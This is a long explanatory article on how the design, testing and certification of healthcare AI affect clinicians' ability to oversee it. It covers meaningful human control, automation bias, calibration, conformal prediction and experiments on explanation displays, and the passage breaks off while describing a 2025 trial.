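# How the design, testing and certification of healthcare AI affect human control

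## What human control of a healthcare AI system requires

Healthcare AI is software that applies patterns learned from data to some part of a patient's care. Hospitals and clinics use it to estimate who will fall ill, read scans, draft notes and messages, suggest treatment and, in a few places, carry out steps such as renewing a prescription. An article in BMJ (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The clinician who does this is the system's overseer, who must check it, correct it or stop it. How well she can do so depends a good deal on the people who designed the system, tested it and allowed it onto the market.

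### Four kinds of system

A risk score condenses a patient's record into a number. NarxCare, the main case in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026), estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Doctors and pharmacists in the United States see it alongside the patient's medication data. Image-reading systems analyse scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor then decides what to do.

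Language models draft text for a clinician to sign or give advice on diagnosis and treatment. One model that gives such advice was used in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, and *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises what reviewers found there. Finally, some systems start or complete a step in care without waiting for a clinician to decide. Utah has a pilot programme in which autonomous AI renews prescriptions. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) cites this programme as one sign that questions about autonomous care are no longer hypothetical.

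Only some of these products need a regulator's authorisation before sale. In the United States, the FDA's process depends on the device's risk. According to *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools*, from the medical informatics association AMIA, Class I devices are exempt, the FDA clears moderate-risk devices in Class II, and it approves high-risk devices in Class III. The European Union relies on conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the law, which an independent organisation called a notified body often carries out. Both systems start from the intended use, the maker's legal statement of what the product does, for whom and with whose supervision, so the maker has described the overseer's job before any hospital buys the product. According to BMJ, radiology AI counts as medical device software, but emergency departments often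 build their own risk scores outside regulation, and the general-purpose language models in primary care are often unregulated too. Authorised devices can still be recalled, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a count in which this had happened to 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices.

### In, on and out of the loop

Hospitals and regulators usually describe the human role by its place in the sequence of events, or "loop". With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output and decides whether and how to use it. For example, radiologists confirm, modify or reject each assessment made by a prostate MRI model described in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines a human on the loop as an arrangement in which the tool initiates an action, staff supervise afterwards, and the tool escalates cases that meet preset criteria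 for uncertainty or exception. A human out of the loop neither approves nor supervises outputs. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but its outputs are hidden from everyone giving care, so nobody needs to control it yet.

One product can combine several of these. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes an AI system that reads prostate MRI scans, rules out disease on some and sends uncertain ones to manual review. A rule for passing a case to a person is called deferral. The radiologist is in the loop for the scans sent to her and at most on the loop for the rest.

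None of these terms covers how much the person understands or whether their objection would change anything. AMIA describes human-in-the-loop as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) is harsher, describing it as mostly symbolic reassurance, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning an algorithm's output. If this is right, regulators learn very little by asking only whether a human is in the loop.

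### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard than having a human in the loop. A soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls almost nothing, so diplomats and campaigners began to ask for "meaningful" human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) provided the philosophical account of the phrase that most later work draws on.

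Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons, so that a strong reason against the action would have stopped it in a good range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process and derive two necessary conditions for human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

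Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual. The head-scan reader passes if it would give a negative result when there is no blood on the scan and would flag blood when there is, including on another scanner or in a much older patient. A good record so far does not show this, because software can give correct results by detecting the wrong property. In the paper's example, a classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

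Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that the same person understands that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it. The same problem could arise in a hospital if a vendor's engineers know that their image-reading system misses small bleeds but the radiologist who signs the report does not.

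Before relying on a system, users should check that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have an equal duty to make that check feasible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn this into the engineering goal that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system.

The standard's authors concede that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, since it may track the reasons of someone with bad aims. They also concede that tracking depends on a prior decision about whose reasons count. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single action. This may happen when a patient must choose between a few more months of life and milder side effects, and it is then unclear what output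 would count as tracking her reasons.

### Three strands of control in health

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched five databases and a collection of AI ethics guidelines and found 42 health-related documents that used the term "meaningful human control". Most used it loosely. Twenty-eight contained only one or two paragraphs on it, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. The reviewers coded 168 passages for such things as who enables control, who exercises it and what it is for, and the most common code in every group was "unspecified". They concluded that the health field had no robust concept of meaningful human control. Their search ended in September 2021, before language models had spread through clinics, but in 2026 Pozzi and Santoni de Sio still call the concept underdeveloped for clinical practice.

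In its place Hille and colleagues propose to look at control as three strands of activity:

- **Enabling** control means creating the conditions for it. The documents named designers most often here (19 mentions), then legislators (6) and researchers (4).
- **Exercising** control, which the review also calls enacting it, means reviewing, monitoring and intervening during use. Clinicians dominate (25 mentions), well ahead of patients (5).
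- **Evaluating** control means finding out whether it existed in practice. The documents had almost nothing to offer on who should do this, apart from two mentions of executive authorities.

The strands feed back into one another. If an evaluation shows that clinicians approve outputs without reading them, the designers should revise the system. A regulator who certifies a product before sale is mostly concerned with enabling control, and can know only a little about how a particular ward will exercise it at night.

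Hille and colleagues also warn of what they call the labelling gap. People may take the label "under meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is justified, which is a separate ethical question. Hille, Hummel and Braun compare this danger to greenwashing in *Outgrowing the infancy?*, a blog post on the review. A few of the documents they reviewed question the demand for meaningful human control itself. One, on surgical robots, argues that in some emergencies surgeons may have to give up meaningful control for the patient's benefit.

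### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen offer a more practical list of what exercising control requires. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, human judgment protects patients only if the overseer knows the system, has enough time to weigh its output, has the authority to disagree with it and can intervene in practice.

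To control an AI system, clinicians need to know its intended use, what data it learned from and where it tends to fail. They have years of medical training but little computational training, as AMIA notes, so someone has to give them this information in a form they can use. Overseeing a system that takes actions requires more knowledge. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, argues that the overseer of such a system may need to know its current state, the actions it has taken, what it will do next and the conditions under which it stops.

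Time is the condition that a busy department is most likely to fail to meet, and without it a clinician can do little more than click "approve". Authority means that her objection counts, both with her employer and in the software. Yu describes the ability to intervene as being able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. A clinician cannot do any of these if she learns of an action only after it has become irreversible.

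An overseer can secure very little of this on her own. Managers set the staffing, vendors write the documentation, and designers decide whether to include a stop button. The commentary therefore recommends that hospitals build in the four conditions from procurement until the system is retired. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II similarly argues that current regulatory oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to handle each recommendation safely. Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing the work into layers, in which a radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer can demand retraining.

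These four conditions are reasoned proposals, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals that meet them all harm fewer patients. In a wider review of the evidence on AI safety, Sebin and Karaman Sebin find little proof that governance processes of any kind reduce harm. The argument for the conditions is that oversight plainly fails without them.

### Whose reasons reach the system

NarxCare leaves doctors with authority only on paper. Officially it supports decisions, and doctors remain free to prescribe an opioid to a patient with a high risk score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in practice, possible legal liability pressures doctors to follow the score. Their larger point is that a system can track, or respond to, only the reasons it receives, and it never receives some patients' reasons.

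The company has not fully disclosed how it calculates the score, but legal research that the two authors cite lists the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy among the inputs. Long trips may mean that the patient is looking for a compliant prescriber, but they may equally mean that the patient lives in the countryside. Distance can therefore be a misleading signal, like the snow in the wolf example. Better data might fix that problem, but it would not give patients a chance to explain themselves. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score without giving her that chance, and her record was later found to include her pet's medication.

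Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers, such as by giving their word less credit than it deserves. They distinguish three ways it can exclude a patient's reasons. Clinicians may treat her as a source of data and never ask her anything (the objectification constraint). Repeated dismissal may wear down her confidence until she can no longer argue her case (the capacity constraint). Or she may be able to argue it but stay silent because she has decided that nobody will listen (the self-silencing constraint). They conclude that patients should be among the people in control, and that tracking requires epistemic justice.

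The evidence for these claims is uneven. Prescribers have told researchers that they decline to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles unless the condition is acute and verifiable. The claims about the two constraints that work through the patient's silence rest more on plausibility than on observation of NarxCare patients. The argument is also weaker where the patient's account matters less to the decision, which the authors accept may be true of radiology.

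### When review removes errors and when it adds them

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions will let some errors through. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion because it agrees with their own first impression. Experiments confirm that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. Overseers also reject some correct outputs, which Gaube and colleagues count among the risks that oversight itself introduces.

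Suppose the head-scan reader processes 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist reviews every result. She notices and corrects 60% of the errors, which is her catch rate, leaving 20. She also wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct results, which adds 19 new errors. Her review reduces the total by 11, from 50 errors to 39, but she introduced nearly half of those that remain.

In general, let N be the number of cases, e the AI's error rate, c the overseer's catch rate and w her rate of wrong overrides. Then:

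errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w]

Without review there would be N × e errors. Review makes results worse when it adds more errors than it corrects, which happens when (1 − e) × w is greater than e × c. It therefore helps only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. If an AI errs in 5% of cases, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. The radiologist in the example is 30 times as likely. If automation bias halved her catch rate to 30%, 35 of the original errors would remain and she would add 19 new ones, for a total of 54, compared with 50 without review.

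The same condition has an awkward consequence for good software. In the table, only the AI changes, while the radiologist keeps her catch rate of 60% and her wrong override rate of 2%.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Old errors left after review | New errors from wrong overrides | Total after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 42 fewer |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 11 fewer |
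| 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 28 | 8 more |
| 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 24 | 14 more |

The break-even point is an AI error rate of w/(c + w), here about 3.2%. Below that rate, this radiologist does more harm than good, even though her own skill has not declined. The table probably overstates her usefulness, since the errors that a better system still makes may well be harder to spot. There are signs that human involvement can also worsen results outside invented examples. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but cautions that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

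Reports on real deployments seldom include all the numbers the formula needs. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers judged that the language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. If the other 48 were missing because clinicians rejected them, clinicians caught about 42% of the harmful advice. Whether review reduced errors overall then depends on how often clinicians also rejected sound advice in the remaining 1,354 encounters. If all errors count equally, doing so more than 48 times (3.5%) would have outweighed the benefit, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin do not report that rate. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool.

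A simple count also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed bleed does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan, review can be worth having even when it increases the number of errors. In the last row of the table, the radiologist corrects 6 errors and adds about 20, so her review reduces total harm if each error she corrects would have done more than about 3.3 times the harm of each one she adds. And the formula works only when there is a right answer to score the output against. If a patient turns down a recommended treatment because she would rather have fewer side effects, and her doctor overrides the system for that reason, the formula can't count the override as either a correction or an added error.

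## What clinicians see with each output: scores, explanations and uncertainty

Clinicians can correct only the errors they notice, and that depends partly on what designers display beside the AI's output. Some products show only a label, such as "bleeding", while others add a probability, an explanation or a sign that the patient is unusual. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, FDA guidance calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Regulators have some hope that clinicians who can see the reasoning will catch more mistakes, and several experiments have now tested this.

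### What each display could reveal

| What the screen shows | Error it could help a clinician notice | Error it tends to leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A label alone | An answer that contradicts what she has already seen for herself | Anything she would have missed too |
| A probability | A close call that a label would make look certain | A confident mistake |
| A highlighted image region | A finding that rests on the wrong part of the scan | A misreading of the right part |
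| A list of influential factors | Reliance on a fact that should not count, or should count the other way | The absence of a fact that the model never received |
| Source passages | Advice that the cited text does not support | Advice that fits its source but not this patient |
| Similar past cases | A comparison with patients who differ in some important way | Wrong diagnoses in the records of those patients |
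| A warning that the case is unlike the training data | An answer outside the range in which anyone has tested the model | Mistakes on ordinary patients |

Lists of influential factors can expose some of a model's mistakes. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the training data, but only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who saw "asthma: lowers risk" on the screen would probably object at once, whereas a low risk score alone would not reveal the mistake. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of an intensive-care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. But these are faults of the whole model, so developers can look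 for them before release, while a clinician has to spot them one patient at a time.

A model's confidence score may not drop when a patient differs from the patients in its training data, so warning clinicians about unfamiliar cases requires a separate check of how large that difference is. One interviewee in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) recalls watching a model give a fluent recommendation for a patient whose circumstances were absent from its training data. The recommendation had the same confidence score as one for a textbook case.

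### Calibration

A probability is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, the event happens in about 90%. Suppose that a program reads 1,000 head scans and gives each one of three probabilities of bleeding:

| Stated probability | Scans | Scans with bleeding | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 70 | 10% | 0 points |
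| 50% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 points |

Researchers often summarise the gaps as a calibration error, which *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) defines as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 percentage points. This small average obscures the largest gap, which is in the group where a radiologist is most likely to defer to the program. In that group, the program states 90% confidence but is right in only 60% of cases.

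A program can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. The scans show bleeding in 210 of the 1,000 cases, so a program that gave every scan a 21% probability of bleeding would have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, which penalises this, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting bleeding as 1 and no bleeding as 0. Lower is better. The useless program scores about 0.166, which is worse than the overconfident program's 0.146.

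Even a perfectly calibrated program would be wrong on 10 of every 100 scans that it rated at 90%, and an overseer couldn't identify those 10 from the rating. She can use calibrated probabilities to decide which group of scans to review more slowly, and designers can use them to decide which cases she sees.

### Conformal prediction

Another way to show uncertainty is to return more than one answer. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the designer chooses to accept. It works with any model that outputs probabilities and needs no retraining, but it does need data from past patients with known diagnoses that the developers kept out of the training data. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease,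 describes the steps.

A hypothetical model assigns probabilities to three causes of acute respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Its designer wants sets of causes that include the true one at least 80% of the time, so α = 0.2.

1. She runs the model on nine past patients. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the model had rated the truth as unlikely. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
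2. She finds the threshold at position (n + 1) × (1 − α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8 in this list. The eighth score is 0.60.
3. For each new patient, the set includes every diagnosis that scores 0.60 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40%.

If the model gives a new patient 80% for pneumonia, 15% for heart failure and 5% for COPD, the set is {pneumonia}. If it gives 48%, 42% and 10%, the set is {pneumonia, heart failure}.

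The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the set contains her true diagnosis. Real calibration samples are larger. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500 cases.

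*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, on lung cancer, recommends that doctors take a set with two diagnoses to mean that the measurements do not settle the question. The patient then needs closer monitoring or another test, and the set gives no reason to change her treatment. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not well defined. For example, the set {pneumonia, heart failure} doesn't show the doctor how much likelier one is than the other. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones as well.

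The "rescue rate" in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* is how often the set includes the right answer when the top answer is wrong. It is an upper limit on the share of these errors that the set could help a clinician correct, though she still has to pick the right answer from the set.

### Why the guarantee can fail for a subgroup

The 1 − α guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose a model with a 90% guarantee handles 1,000 patients, 100 of them over 80. Its sets contain the true diagnosis for 846 of the 900 younger patients (94%) and 54 of the 100 older ones (54%). The total is 900 out of 1,000, so the guarantee holds exactly, even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for almost half of the older patients. This can happen because most of the scores used to set the threshold come from younger patients. If a hospital then uses the model on a geriatric ward, the patients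 no longer resemble the calibration sample and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) found a similar failure in images of abdominal organs. A standard method met its target overall but fell short of it on the images where uncertainty was highest. It returned two or more answers for only 10 of 17,778 test images. The paper proposes tuning the method to reduce the worst shortfall in any group.

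Designers can also set a separate threshold for each group, if they know which groups matter and have data on enough past patients in each. But Barber and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021) that, without further assumptions, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual and still return usefully small sets.

The method also does not correct the model's underlying probabilities. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of retinal disease screening, the method brought one model close to its target even though the model's uncorrected sets had almost never contained the right answer. If a clinician saw that model's probabilities beside the corrected sets, the probabilities would still be unreliable.

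### A biased model with its reasons on display

Uncertainty displays show clinicians when to doubt an output, and explanations are supposed to show them why. For human control, the important test is what clinicians do when the output is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-ray regions that most influenced the model.

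Some of the models were biased on purpose. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its on-screen heatmaps showed that something was wrong, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* puts accuracy with these models at 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with heatmaps. Heatmaps therefore reduced the loss by about a fifth, but the difference was not statistically significant.

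Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but the reader has to work out what in those parts mattered. Someone who assumes that the model works may dismiss a bright patch over the spine as noise. The experiment is a limited guide to practice because nine written cases are too few for clinicians to learn how a tool tends to behave. A clinician who used the same biased model for months might become suspicious of it.

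Heatmaps may not add much to good models either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence for visual explanations is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

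### Boxes and textbook examples

Another experiment, from 2024, compared two types of explanation. Each of 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious part of the image (a local explanation). Others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray (a global explanation).

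| | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physician accuracy, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong under both designs, and the small difference between them was not significant. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether or not it was correct. The researchers called this speed of agreement "simple trust".

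Physicians' review of the advice barely improved accuracy with boxes and reduced it with typical examples. With boxes, the advice was wrong in 191 of 774 readings, and the physicians' final answers were wrong in 188. With typical examples, the advice was wrong in 238 of 961 readings and the final answers in 282. Radiologists wrote the explanations to imitate a good system, and most participants were still in training. Every physician saw some sort of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than no explanation.

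Each piece of advice also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists more than typical examples did only if the score was low, whereas they helped the other physicians more only if it was high. The same display can therefore affect overseers differently, which is a problem for a designer who expects both groups to use the product.

### Persuasion without information

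Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) offer a general explanation for results like these in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*. They argue that most decision-support tools give doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgment, and that the "support" mostly justifies those conclusions. If so, better justifications will lead doctors to agree more often, whether or not the conclusions are right.

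Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which a team led by Orson Xu tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, on images of skin disease. The team compared an AI prediction and confidence level alone with three additions: similar images, a heatmap and a plain-language explanation from a language model, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, but they did best with no explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Participants also often found vague rationales more convincing than specific ones.

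*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which participants saw an AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. The prediction raised their accuracy but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy.

Source passages should be a better check, since a reader can compare them with the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, looked at CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong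 answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where physicians found at least one supporting source and on 65.8% of the others, so the lack of a supporting source was a good reason to doubt its answer, and the physicians treated it as one. But when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had been right switched to it. This contrast is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign support at random, so physicians who already liked CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favorably.

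### Explanations that help on some tasks

The best evidence on the other side comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and asked each to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or as a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI. The plain answer added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

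The ranked list did worst when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, which is when control matters most. Radiologists who saw the list followed the wrong choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% for those who read the step-by-step argument. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options create an illusion of completeness and discourage doctors from looking further. A conformal set is also a list of named options, so designers would do well to check whether it has the same effect.

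Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists judge whether an answer is right, but their figures support a narrower claim. Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, which those who saw the plain answer followed in 25% to 31% of cases. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, the step-by-step group followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. One would expect radiologists who were checking the reasoning to follow the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty.

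Some of the gain may also have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). The gain remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most.

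*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found a similar imbalance. It compared a system that showed the tools it had used with a model that showed only its reasoning. By the paper's measures, distrust in correct outputs was 4.6% for the tool-using system and 52.9% for the reasoning-only model. Trust in incorrect outputs differed much less, at 23.9% and 27.4%.

Across these experiments, explanations often help clinicians accept sound advice instead of wrongly overriding it. The evidence that explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice is much weaker. Clinicians do not gain control if explanations simply make them more likely to accept all advice, right or wrong.

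### Displayed uncertainty in use

Warnings about a particular output may more directly help clinicians catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Blinded reviewers scored the second group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

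This result is encouraging. The design may have worked because the traffic light gave physicians something closer to a second opinion, rather than the recommending model's own justification to inspect. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together, and half of the recommendations were wrong. In a clinic where one recommendation in 50 is wrong, some good recommendations would get a red light, and physicians might learn to ignore red lights.

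An uncertainty score alone seems to have less effect. In the small user study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts who saw only the scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining why the model was uncertain lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that came with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and in four responses confidence rose because the explanation matched the experts' own doubts about the case.

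### Cues for the clinician's own reasoning

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat a display as a collection of cues, each of which may affect a doctor's thinking differently, rather than assuming it exists to make someone accept or reject a recommendation. Their test case was sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give these patients and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure, so there may be no correct answer for an AI system to explain.

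The researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they planned treatment for four complex patients, three with an AI display and one without. The displays drew on records of similar past patients and combined eight cues:

- features that the patient shared with similar patients
- features that were unusual among them
- a risk score
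- the difference in risk between treatment plans
- how often other clinicians had chosen a plan
- whether most of them had agreed on one
- the mention of a plan
- a recommended plan

The list of shared features, the cue closest to a conventional explanation, had no influence that the researchers could observe, but unusual features did. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid, although her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. The flag led doctors to examine the contradiction and make a bolder decision, even though the flagged history favoured caution.

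Merely mentioning a treatment also influenced physicians. For another patient, every AI display listed diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, as an option. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. A designer therefore influences the decision by listing an option, even if the display makes no recommendation.

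The study had few physicians and no agreed right answers, so it can't show that any cue improved care. It suggests that information about the patient can be more useful to an overseer than a justification of the model's answer. Timing also matters, since physicians said they wanted to see the unusual features only after forming their own impression.

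## Order, defaults and drafts: how clinicians come to accept an output

The same output can reach a clinician in different ways. Suppose the head-scan program wrongly reports no bleeding. In one hospital, the radiologist studies the scan, enters her own reading and only then sees the program's answer. If she has seen blood, the two readings conflict and she has to find out why. In a second hospital, "no bleeding" is already in the report when she opens it. She can accept it with one click, but to correct it she must notice the bleed, decide to trust her eyes over the program, delete the text and write her own. In a third hospital, she can sign a batch of 40 reports that the program rated as normal, so she may never open the scan.

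Designers and managers make these choices, and the radiologist usually can't change them. Experiments have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan. They should have been well placed to resist bad advice, because all had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

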